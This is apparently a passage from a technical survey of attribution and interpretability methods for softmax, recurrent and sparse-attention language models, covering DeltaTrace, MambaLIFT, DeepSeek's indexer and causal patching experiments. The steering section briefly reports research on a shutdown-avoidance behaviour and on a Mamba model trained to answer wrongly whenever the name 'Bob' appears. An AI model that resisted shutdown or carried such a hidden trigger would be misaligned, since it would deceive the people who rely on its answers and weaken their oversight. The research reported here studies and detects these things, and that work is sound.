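The bars denote averages over the two runs. Suppose one token's weight rises from 0.5 in the reference run to 0.8, and its value rises from 2 to 10. A second token has a value of zero in both runs. The head's output then rises from 1 to 8, an increase of 7. The change in value contributes 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 of that increase, and the change in weight contributes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

The 1.8 then goes back through the softmax to the query-key scores. Raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' weights, so the rule has to include this competition. For each weight, DeltaTrace computes

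ℓ = (p₁ − p₀) / (ln p₁ − ln p₀)

where p₀ is the weight in the reference and p₁ the weight in the original. Each query-key score then gets the slope ℓᵢ(mᵢ − m̄), where mᵢ is the slope that arrives at weight i and m̄ is the average of these slopes, weighted by ℓ. In the example, the slopes for the two scores are 1.30 and −1.30. If only the first score changed, it must have risen by 1.39 to produce the new weights, and 1.30 × 1.39 gives 1.8 again. Nothing is left over for a constant term, as there is in AttnLRP, because constants cancel when the method compares two runs.

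DeltaTrace divides the credit for an attention score between the query and the key, so it can give relevance to words that direct the model to an answer as well as to words that supply the answer. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a passage mentions William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which of them the question is about.

#### The Gated DeltaNet rule

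A Gated DeltaNet layer has more products to divide. Written one step at a time, the update given earlier is

T = αᵢ Sᵢ₋₁, the old state after decay
r = T kᵢ, what the state already returns for the new key
u = βᵢ (vᵢ − r), the correction to write
Sᵢ = T + u kᵢᵀ, the new state
yᵢ = Sᵢ qᵢ, the output

Each line multiplies quantities that can differ between the two runs, except for the addition of T in the fourth. DeltaTrace uses two calculations to divide the change in a product between its factors. For the decay step, one multiplies the change in the state by the original decay factor, and the change in the decay factor by the reference state. The other uses the reference decay factor and the original state instead. Both calculations follow all five lines through the whole text and give the correct total, and DeltaTrace averages their results within each layer. At every step, the slope for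 the state combines the state's effect on the current output with its effect on all later states.

In the earlier example of a fact, a chapter heading and a question, the heading's decay factor cut the fact's contribution from 1 to 0.05. Suppose that replacing the fact sets its content to 0, and replacing the heading sets its decay factor to 1. The fact's contribution is then 0.05 in the original and 0 in the reference. One calculation gives the fact 0.05 and the heading 0, while the other gives the fact 1 and the heading −0.95. Averaging the two gives the fact 0.525 and the heading −0.475.

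MambaLRP's rule for the recurrence would assign relevance of 0.05 to the fact and zero to the heading. An implied map gives the same values because both methods treat the decay factor as a constant. DeltaTrace shows that the heading strongly counteracted the fact's effect.

#### Results on a hybrid model

Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, which has mostly Gated DeltaNet layers, on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. Two of their measures come from deleting the highest-ranked tokens and tracking the response's score. RISE is the area under the score curve, and MAS adds a penalty when the drop in score doesn't match the share of relevance removed. Lower is better for both. DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks and a lower MAS on 12.

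The table shows six of the tasks. In the first four, the model looks up keys in a long text and reports their values, and recall is the percentage of evidence tokens that rank in the top 10 per cent. The last two have a budget of 30 per cent. HotpotQA questions require combining facts, and recall there is the percentage of questions for which the selected text contains every supporting fact.

| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
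|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 52.9 | 71.9 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Four keys | 38.6 | 54.2 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| Eight keys | 10.7 | 14.6 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| One key with eight values | 22.3 | 26.4 | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Ten-step variable chain | 81.9 | 94.2 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| HotpotQA | 58.3 | 95.8 | 0.215 | 0.147 |

The HotpotQA result is impressive, but it comes from only 48 questions, of which DeltaTrace covered 46 and FlashTrace 28. With eight keys, DeltaTrace missed about 85 per cent of the evidence tokens and did worse than FlashTrace on both deletion measures. Finding the evidence within a fixed budget gets harder as the amount of evidence grows, but a user tracing the sources of a long, composite answer would have the same problem.

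On the hybrid model, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace only with FlashTrace. They don't explain how they applied FlashTrace to Gated DeltaNet layers, so part of DeltaTrace's lead may come from FlashTrace being poorly suited to the model. On Qwen3-8B, which has only softmax layers, they compared seven methods. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE on 10 tasks and the lowest MAS on 11, but AttnLRP had slightly higher recall on HotpotQA, at 87.5 per cent against 85.4.

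The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace because it replaces tokens with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses in its reference. Recall doesn't have this problem, and DeltaTrace had a larger lead on that measure.

The computation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Over 16 examples on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds. Like FlashAttention, DeltaTrace works through the attention tables in small blocks, so its extra memory grows only in proportion to the text's length.

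### MambaLIFT and the choice of rules

Kakati and Puhan (November 2026) developed a similar method, *MambaLIFT*, for VMamba, an image model that scans each picture in four directions. MambaLIFT also compares two runs and divides up the difference between their scores for the predicted class. A Mamba layer writes to its state by multiplying the step size, the write vector and the input, so MambaLIFT needs a rule for dividing an effect among three factors. Each factor receives the effect of its own change, half of any extra effect it produces together with one other factor, and a third of any extra effect that requires all three.

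Suppose three factors rise from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so their product rises from 1 to 24. The rule divides the increase of 23 into 5.5, 8 and 9.5. If the factors changed one after another in that order, they would receive 1, 4 and 18. Both divisions add up to 23, but the last factor's share is nearly twice as large in the second.

Kakati and Puhan tested such alternatives on 1,000 images, and every version added up to exactly the right total. Changing the factors one after another gave maps with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the original maps. The correlation fell to 0.54 when the rule that carries relevance back through the state used only the reference decay factors instead of the average of the two runs.

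The choice of reference mattered even more. With a black image as the reference instead of one in the average colour, the correlation was only 0.11. The scores measure relevance compared with the reference, so maps with different references need not contradict each other, but a user has to know which reference a map uses. DeltaTrace also depends on a reference, and Liang and colleagues tested only the end-of-text token as the reference.

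On 1,000 other images, MambaLIFT did slightly better than MambaLRP when the test replaced pixels with the average colour. The area between the curves was 4.16 versus 3.88 on the smaller VMamba and 3.81 versus 3.72 on the larger one. With blurred pixels, there was no clear difference. MambaLIFT's totals were exact, while MambaLRP's typically missed the class score by 31 per cent on the smaller model and 19 per cent on the larger one, partly because biases and normalisation absorbed relevance.

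This precision makes MambaLIFT slower than MambaLRP. It averages over four references and took 8.7 seconds per image on the smaller model when it processed them one at a time, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. Some of the difference comes from MambaLIFT's higher numerical precision. The tested models have only one number per channel in the state and no output gate, so the results may not carry over to Mamba language models.

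### Removing text and running the model again

Perturbation methods remove parts of the prompt and record how the probability of the response changes. They don't require access to the model's layers or gradients, so they can explain a closed model if its developer makes those probabilities available.

The simplest version removes one sentence at a time. For a prompt with 100 sentences, this takes 101 forward passes, including one for the full prompt. But if two sentences contain the answer, removing either one may change nothing, in which case both would get a score of zero.

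Shapley values address this problem by adding the sentences back one at a time in a random order and recording how much each one changes the output. A sentence's score is the average change it causes over all possible orders. In the example, each of the two sentences is added before the other in half of the orders, so they share the credit equally. An exact calculation for 100 sentences would need the output for 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Shapley sampling uses a limited number of random orders instead, but 50 orders would still take about 5,000 forward passes.

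ContextCite, a 2024 forerunner of AT2, reduces this computation. It removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear formula that predicts the response's log-probability from the sentences that remain. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. A few dozen passes can be enough if only a few sentences matter, but a linear formula can't show that two sentences help only in combination.

Tracing relevance to individual tokens takes much more computation. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that even methods that scale linearly need one forward pass per token. Relevance propagation needs two forward passes and one backward pass when it saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. They tested a Shapley method only on image models because it required too much computation for larger language models. *TracLLM* similarly describes Shapley methods as inaccurate, computationally demanding or both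 for long prompts.

Extra computation doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, a method that masked one part of the prompt at a time recovered 41 per cent of the evidence in ten-step variable chains, compared with 91 per cent for DeltaTrace. One likely reason is that the fixed response already contains some intermediate results, so masking one part makes little difference. Still, each perturbation measures an actual change in the output, while the backward methods depend on a convention for dividing that change.

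### Would this be easier without softmax?

Linear attention is easier to explain in its simplest form, which leaves out the division that makes the weights add up to 1. The weights are then plain products of transformed queries and keys, so relevance propagation can split each product between the query, key and value without a constant term.

The advantage disappears if the layer keeps the division. Doubling every query-key product then leaves the weights unchanged, so gradient × input gives the products a total relevance of zero. Achtibat and colleagues describe the same effect in normalisation layers, where a constant term would absorb 99 per cent of the relevance. They avoid it by treating the divisor as a constant, so the relevance scores again omit some of the input's influence.

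Removing softmax from attention does little to simplify tracing relevance in current models. Most current recurrent layers replace it with operations that are at least as difficult to trace through. Gated DeltaNet, for example, multiplies changing quantities several times per token and carries the results through the whole text. Results for Mamba suggest that the choice of rule matters most for these steps, since removing the recurrence repair nearly eliminated MambaLRP's ImageNet score and changing the carry rule greatly altered MambaLIFT's maps. For softmax, by contrast, DeltaTrace has an exact formula. Hybrid models also keep some softmax layers, and language models use another softmax to turn their final scores into word probabilities.

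### What a token score leaves out

A token score shows how much a token mattered to an output, but not which position read which. If a model answers "steel" after reading cherry=steel, DeltaTrace can show how much the original word raised the answer's probability. It can't show whether the answer position read that word directly in a softmax layer or received it through a recurrent state. These scores therefore can't replace attention maps in tools that identify retrieval heads or compare how much each head attends to the source.

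DeltaTrace computes a slope for every attention weight in the softmax layers, but it adds the slopes up in small blocks and then reuses the memory. A program could save the individual slopes for selected positions. The Gated DeltaNet layers have no such weights, so information about token pairs in those layers has to come from an implied map or a method such as LaTIM.

Backward methods can also assign relevance to a model's internal parts. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responds to text about cold places. When they switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in a candy store.

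That example shows that internal relevance can lead researchers to a part with a real effect, but Kakati and Puhan found that the amount of relevance poorly predicts the size of the effect. They reset individual parts of VMamba to their reference values and compared the resulting change in the class score with each part's relevance. The rank correlation was 0.24 for the whole recurrent branch and −0.11 for its memory. On average, MambaLIFT attributed 30 per cent of the score difference to memory, yet preventing the model from carrying differences forward in its state raised the class score.

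## Do sparse attention methods keep a readable map?

Sparse attention methods keep a true attention map over the tokens they select, because each head still applies softmax to those tokens. All other tokens get a weight of exactly zero. Some newer designs, however, select compressed blends of tokens instead of single tokens. A map with few nonzero weights can be easier to read than a full one, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how much each token influenced the output.

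### Fixed patterns

The simplest methods choose the subset by position. With a sliding window of 128 tokens, the map is a narrow band along the diagonal. Longformer and BigBird, both from 2020, also have a few global tokens that exchange information with every position, which adds full rows and columns to the map. Zeros outside the pattern are uninformative because they appear regardless of the text.

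Information can still travel further than the window, because each layer reads vectors in which the previous layer has already mixed information from nearby tokens. This extends the reach by about 127 tokens per layer, so a 40-layer model could in principle carry information across about 5,000 tokens. In practice, distant tokens seem to contribute little this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a 128-token window in every layer. When the saved keys and values for these windows are missing, the system recomputes them from only the last 128 tokens, although an exact result would need 128 tokens multiplied by the number of layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a negligible loss of quality. But most of the layers also have long-range attention, which may make up for what the windows miss.

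### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects tokens

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) makes a new selection for every token. DeepSeek added it to an existing softmax model by further training, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. Its lightning indexer, a scoring component like the one in Kimi K3.1 Pro, first gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

score(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ ReLU(qₜⱼ·kₛ)

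The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. Each head has a query qₜⱼ and a weight wₜⱼ computed from token t, and all the indexer heads share a single key kₛ computed from token s. ReLU sets negative query-key products to zero. If two heads have weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and their products with a key are 3 and −2, the score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.4. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and the main attention heads apply softmax only to those.

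DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the main attention. In the first stage, it kept full attention and froze everything except the indexer. For each token, it added up the attention weights of all the main heads and rescaled the result to a total of 1, which gave a target row pₜ. The loss was the KL divergence between this row and the softmax of the indexer's scores:

L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ softmax(scoreₜ))

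This stage took only 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek then turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The indexer kept learning from the imitation loss, now restricted to the selected tokens, while the rest of the model learned only from predicting the next token. The sparse model performed about as well as its predecessor and scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long texts.

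The indexer therefore gives every earlier token a relevance score. It compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows quadratically with sequence length, but each comparison takes little compute because the indexer has few heads and uses low-precision numbers. Anyone who runs the open model can save one row of scores per layer instead of one row per head. The softmax of that row estimates the layer's attention averaged over its heads.

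Averaging attention across heads can hide a token that only one head uses. If one of 128 heads puts 0.9 of its weight on a token and the others ignore it, the token's average is 0.007. An accurate indexer would still include it among the 2,048 tokens it selects, since no more than that many can have averages above 0.0005, but the token might look unimportant beside recent tokens and attention sinks. Another weakness is that the restricted loss in the second stage gives no direct signal about rejected tokens. Their scores may therefore become less reliable, and the loss doesn't correct the indexer when it rejects a token the main heads would have used.

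The available examples of indexer selections are mixed. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) examined one layer of a related indexer on a text with one relevant line among many distractors. Tokens in the question selected the relevant line, especially its key and value, far more often than the distractors. In two reasoning examples from *LISA* (2026), however, most of the 256 selected tokens were recent tokens, punctuation or attention sinks. Part of the difference is that the LongCat counts exclude tokens inside the sliding window. *LISA* also presents its examples as illustrations, not as proof that the indexer recovers the full attention map. Selection is therefore weak evidence that a token is relevant, particularly if the token is recent.

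An indexer can be added to a model that has already been trained. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trained one for each of four frozen Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens plus a short continuation. The same approach could add a relevance score to other softmax models, but the scores would still need checking on longer texts.

### What a weight of exactly zero means

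If a DSA layer keeps 2,048 of 100,000 tokens, the other 97,952 (about 98 per cent) have exactly zero direct weight. The layer's main heads all share the same selection, so those tokens have zero direct weight in every main head.

In the sparse layer, the value vectors of those 97,952 tokens could be replaced with anything and the output would stay the same. A small softmax weight doesn't guarantee this, because softmax never produces an exact zero and many tiny weights can add up. If those tokens shared 10 per cent of a full softmax row, each would have a weight of about 0.000001, too small to see on a heat map. Together they could still supply a tenth of the output, or more if their value vectors were long.

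The guarantee covers only the content that one position reads in one layer. A rejected token can still matter to the selection, because a different word in its place might score higher and push another token out. Removing a rejected token from that layer changes nothing, but removing a selected one lets in the token ranked 2,049th. A deletion test on such a model therefore measures the combined effect of losing one token and gaining another.

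The rejected token's information may also arrive indirectly. Suppose a contract gives a deadline on page 2 and mentions "that date" on page 90. An early layer can copy the deadline into the vector for "date". If a later layer selects "date" to answer a question, the original deadline may have zero weight in that layer even though the answer depends on it. Two layers can in principle connect any two positions this way. Each of the 2,048 selected tokens could have drawn on 2,048 others, which gives about 4.2 million routes through a text of 100,000 tokens.

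Different layers can also select different tokens. If 60 layers each selected their 2,048 tokens independently, only about 29 per cent of the text would get no direct weight in any layer. Real selections probably overlap more, so the share should be higher.

### How compression coarsens the map

In DeepSeek's next models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one type of layer, Compressed Sparse Attention, turns every four tokens into one entry and then uses DSA to select among the entries. Another, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and applies softmax over all the entries. Both types can also attend to the last 128 tokens individually. In the smaller model, V4-Flash, 21 layers use an indexer and 20 use Heavily Compressed Attention, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026).

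The next table shows what this means for one token at the end of a 100,000-token text. The last column includes the 128-token window where there is one.

| Layer | Entries available | Entries kept | Tokens with zero direct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100,000 single tokens | 2,048 | 98.0% |
| V4-Pro, compressed sparse | 25,000, from 8 tokens each | 1,024 | 92–96% |
| V4-Pro, heavily compressed | 781, from 128 tokens each | all | none |
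| V4.1-Flash, lower half | 50,000, from 2 tokens each | 512 | 98.8% |
| V4.1-Flash, upper half | 100,000 single tokens | 512 | 99.4% |

In the compressed sparse layers, neighbouring entries overlap, so each one draws on eight tokens. A weight on an entry can show which phrase a head used, but not which word. In the heavily compressed layers, the smallest unit the map can show is about a paragraph long.

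Each merged entry is a sum of one vector per token. The layer sets the proportions separately for each number in the vectors, so one token might supply 90 per cent of the first number and 20 per cent of the second. An entry's weight therefore can't be divided among its tokens as simple percentages. However, if the later normalisation is held fixed, a program can multiply each token's vector by the head's weight for the entry and measure the length of the result, as in the correction for short value vectors described earlier. This would recover a token-level map from the compressed layers, including entries that cover 128 tokens.

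In the V4 models, the weights in a row also add up to less than 1, because each head has a learned constant whose exponential is added to the softmax denominator but which has no value vector. For scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, a constant of 3 lowers the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.64 goes to no token. When no token is useful to a head, the head no longer has to put its weight on a separator or the first token, so the map should contain fewer misleading peaks.

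V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, drops the heavily compressed layers and returns to single tokens in the upper half of the network. Of its 40 layers, eight select which entries to read, 30 reuse an earlier layer's selection, and two have only the sliding window. The eight selections cover at most 5,632 tokens, so for any position in a 100,000-token text, at least 94 per cent of the tokens have zero direct weight in every layer.

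The indexer scores are less complete in V4.1-Flash. Only four indexers score all the available entries. The other four search a pool of up to 16,384 candidates from an earlier layer, so in a long text they leave the remaining entries unscored. DeepSeek also trained the model with sparse attention from the start, so a full softmax map computed from its queries and keys wouldn't match anything the model did, even in training.

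Other developers have adopted learned indexers in 2026. *DoSA* (2026) lists MiniMax-M3, LongCat-2.0 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose indexer has only four query heads. Researchers are trying to avoid scoring every token, which would remove the complete row of relevance scores. *AttentionIndex* (2026) evaluates faster methods by the fraction of the full indexer's selection they recover. *DoSA*'s method skips work only where a token provably would not have been selected.

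Some methods select whole blocks and then compute attention weights for the individual tokens inside them. The final map is as detailed as DSA's, but the selection can miss an important token. *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) warns that a block's summary can hide the token with the most weight. Suppose one block of 64 tokens has a single score of 10 and zeros elsewhere, while another has a score of 1 for every token. Averaging the keys gives block scores of 0.16 and 1, which ranks the second block higher, even though softmax over both blocks would put more than 99 per cent of the weight on the first. V4.1-Flash avoids this problem in its candidate pool by ranking each block of eight positions by its highest score.

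### Does sparser attention explain more?

Researchers had also tried to make attention sparse by changing the softmax function itself. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the number so that the remaining weights add up to 1. Entmax is a family of functions with a setting α. As *The Explanation Game* (2020) explains, α = 1 gives softmax, α = 2 gives sparsemax, and any value above 1 can produce exact zeros. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the weights are:

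| Function | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (α = 1) | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Entmax (α = 1.5) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sparsemax (α = 2) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

These functions still have to compute every score, so they don't save work the way DSA does. They were appealing partly because they would give a reader fewer highlighted words to consider.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention is easier to interpret in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They trained LSTM and small transformer classifiers on three text-classification tasks, using sparsemax and sparsegen, a version with adjustable sparsity. Like Jain and Wallace, they used Kendall's τ to compare attention weights with gradient-based importance, both for the original words and for the mixed vectors that the attention layer reads.

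| Model and task | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Mixed vectors, softmax | Mixed vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, long film reviews | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, short film reviews | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, news topics | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, long film reviews | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, short film reviews | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
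| Transformer, news topics | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Sparse attention was usually a better guide to which vectors mattered, but not to which words mattered. The correlation between attention and word importance fell in four of the six cases, and it also tended to fall when Meister and colleagues gradually increased the sparsity on long film reviews. They concluded that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable without further evidence.

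That conclusion is sound, but the evidence that sparsity makes things worse is weaker. When importance was measured by leave-one-out instead of gradients, sparsemax raised the correlation for words in three cases and lowered it in three. Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage a model to mix words more thoroughly before the attention layer, but their measure of mixing was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of the six cases. They also write that the importance of words became more spread out as the sparsity setting rose, but the sign of the correlation they print indicates the opposite.

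Some experiments favour sparse attention. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022), a model had to find the one relevant patch in an input and classify it. The paper measured how often the attention picked the right patch, and sparsemax improved this measure by more than 10 per cent. The task has a known answer and separate patches, so it largely avoids the mixing that made the text classifiers hard to interpret.

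### Training attention to be sparse

Newer work makes sparsity a training goal throughout the network. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate, either open or closed, to every query-key pair in already trained language models. The head multiplies each softmax weight by its gate, so a closed gate blocks that token's value completely. They then trained the models further to reduce the expected number of open gates while holding prediction loss near a chosen target. If the loss rises above the target, the penalty on open gates automatically weakens.

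| Model | Connections kept | Original loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. Reaching the targets exactly would raise perplexity by about 2 per cent for GPT-2 and 4 per cent for OLMo. OLMo also largely kept its scores on a set of standard benchmarks.

Draye and colleagues give two reasons for not using DSA's method of keeping the top k tokens. First, a fixed k gives every query the same number of connections, but the sparse GPT-2 averages far fewer than one per query. Many of its heads do nothing at most positions, which even k = 1 would not allow. Second, imposing a hard limit on a finished model immediately damages its performance.

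They then looked for circuits, the small sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with neutral values or values from an altered prompt, and counted how many heads had to stay intact to preserve 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. Most of the 9 had the clear diagonal pattern of induction heads. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

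The sparse maps also made it easier to trace how one internal feature affects another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Computing a complete graph of these effects took minutes instead of hours, because a program can skip closed connections.

These results are compatible with those of Meister and colleagues, whose sparse attention layer read vectors that an encoder had already mixed, so even a few vectors could depend on many words. Draye and colleagues made the mixing sparse in every head and layer and tested the result by intervening on the model, which gives better evidence about mechanisms than a correlation with gradients. But they measured how small the circuits were, not whether a single attention map ranks the input tokens correctly, and they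 warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

The method also changes the model. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation. A circuit in the sparse copy may differ from the one in the original, even if both give the same answers. The training texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so a DSA layer that keeps 2,048 tokens would have kept every token.

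## What do causal experiments show in models with few or no softmax layers?

Researchers can find out what a model relies on without an attention map by changing one internal part while the model runs and recording how the output changes. This works on both recurrent and softmax layers. In hybrid models, which contain both, such experiments suggest that a few softmax layers retrieve most of the information from earlier text, while the recurrent layers before them largely determine what to retrieve.

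Removal switches off part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero or to an average value, to test whether the model needs it. Patching copies an internal vector from one run into a run with a different prompt, to test whether that vector is enough to change the answer. Knockout blocks information from passing from one token to another, to test whether the model needs that route.

### How Mamba recalls a fact

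Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, patched the 2.8-billion-parameter version of the original Mamba, which has no softmax attention. They used 400 facts that the model knew. For each one, they ran it on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it on the same prompt about Pelé, replaced one vector with the saved one, and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

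indirect effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

Each p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.8 for Jordan, 0.1 for Pelé and 0.45 after patching, the indirect effect is 0.5.

In Mamba, patching had a strong effect at the last token of the person's name up to about layer 46. In later layers that effect became negligible, and the effect at the last token of the prompt jumped to 1. The information needed for the answer therefore seems to move from the name to the end of the prompt around layer 46. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, showed a similar but less sharp change.

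A knockout experiment should show which tokens supply this information, but in Mamba it is hard to block only the information that passes from one token to another, because the layer's convolution spreads part of each token's information to other positions before the recurrence starts. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore blocked the flow of information from a token to all later tokens. They did this by replacing the token's vector, before it entered the convolution, with an average over 10,000 Wikipedia tokens, in ten neighbouring layers at a time.

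Blocking the words outside the subject's name, such as "professionally played", in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50 per cent. Blocking the name lowered that probability most in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48, which agrees with the patching result. But blocking a token also changes every token between it and the end of the prompt, so this experiment can't show that the information reached the last token directly from the name.

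*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) cut single links between tokens by setting individual entries of Ali and colleagues' implied map to zero. They didn't change the convolution, so some information could still bypass the cut. They tested 672 factual prompts that all their models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and blocked links to the last token in nine neighbouring layers at a time. The models included Mamba, Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2.

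In every model, blocking the link from the subject's name in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. This is causal evidence that the model uses the information these entries of the implied map represent. It doesn't show that larger entries matter more than smaller ones, which a reader of the map would want to know.

Other links differed between the architectures. GPT-2 depended on the relation words ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later layers. Only GPT-2 relied heavily on the first token. This makes sense if the first token is an attention sink, which a Mamba layer doesn't need.

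When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been. They leave the cause to future work. The model already ranked the right answer first for all 672 facts, so a change that only made its output more extreme would have had the same effect. Whatever the cause, removing an entry can raise the right answer's probability, and the size of the entry wouldn't reveal this.

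They also sorted each layer's channels by decay rate. Blocking only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking all channels, and blocking the fastest third had little or no effect. The formula for the implied map roughly predicts this, since a fast-decaying channel retains little from a name several tokens back. The result also suggests that a map of the slow channels alone might be more useful than the usual average over all channels.

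### Steering recurrent models

Steering shifts a model's internal vectors in a chosen direction to test whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether this and other tools built for transformers also work on recurrent models. They computed a steering vector by averaging a layer's activations over answers that show some behaviour, such as a wish to avoid being shut down, and subtracting the average over answers that don't. They added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it answered new questions.

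Steering transfers to Mamba, but its effects were modest both there and in a transformer trained on the same text. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and at most 0.2 in the transformer, BTLM-3b. It had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model.

Changing a recurrent model's state can also steer its output. Paulo and colleagues computed the difference between the states that RWKV-v5 reached after "Use French" and "Write in English". When they added half of this difference to the state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, it wrote the story in French. Adding a state vector and an activation vector together had only slightly more effect than adding one alone, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state. These experiments show that the state affects what the model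 writes, but not which input tokens contributed to it.

Their other tests also mostly succeeded. They trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob", then trained simple classifiers on its internal vectors from easy prompts without that name. The classifiers still picked out the right answers on hard questions with "Bob", scoring above 0.7 where 0.5 is chance, so the vectors contained information missing from the model's answers.

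In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used steering to improve performance. They identified layer 20 as a bottleneck in a Mamba with 130 million parameters and removed parts of its activations one at a time. Removing any one of 435 parts lowered prediction accuracy by at least 2 per cent, so they multiplied those parts by five. They multiplied another 155 parts, which mattered less, by two. Repeating the procedure on other recurrent models gave an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks.

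This may not reveal much about the mechanism. The intervention is not very selective, since it amplifies 590 of the layer's 768 parts (77 per cent). The results on IFEval, a test of following instructions, also conflict. The gain reported in the text is 17.5 per cent, but in a separate comparison the steered model scored 72.5 per cent, the same as the original. Still, that comparison suggests the choice of parts matters, because amplifying random parts lowered the score to 67.0 per cent and amplifying all of them lowered it to 61.5 per cent.

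### Which layers retrieve information in a hybrid?

A hybrid can pass information from earlier text through either its recurrent states or its softmax layers. In the gather-and-aggregate account that Bick, Xing and Gu proposed in 2025, a gathering step collects information from nearby tokens, and an aggregating step brings it to the position where the model has to answer. If the text contains mango=wood, gathering would combine the two words at one position, and aggregating would fetch the result when the model answers a question about mango.

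According to Zeng and colleagues, that work traced the advantage of hybrids over purely recurrent models to a few heads that carry out these steps. In hybrids, the softmax layers do the aggregating. If that is right, the few remaining softmax maps should show where most retrieved information comes from.

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrids from scratch. The models had roughly 200 million parameters and alternated softmax layers with sliding-window or recurrent layers. After training, the researchers limited one kind of layer at a time to about the last 2,048 tokens. Prediction error on long texts rose sharply when they limited the softmax layers but barely changed when they limited the other layers, even Gated DeltaNet layers, whose state can in principle hold information from any distance.

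They also hid a sentence in a long text and trained a classifier to identify it from the vector at the last token. Nearly all of the classifier's gain in accuracy came at softmax layers in the middle of the network. So the recurrent states in these models seem to carry little information over long distances. But a question usually comes just before its answer, well within 2,048 tokens, so neither experiment rules out that the recurrent layers help the model process the question.

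### How recurrent layers build the query

Zeng and colleagues tested that possibility in November 2026 with the dictionary task described earlier, in which a model reads eight pairs such as mango=wood and gives the value of one key. They used 100 prompts in each of three formats, including one with a bulleted list and one with the value before the key.

The detailed experiments used four hybrid models. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B use Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0-H 1B and 7B use Mamba-2. Each model answered at least 99 per cent of the main-format questions correctly.

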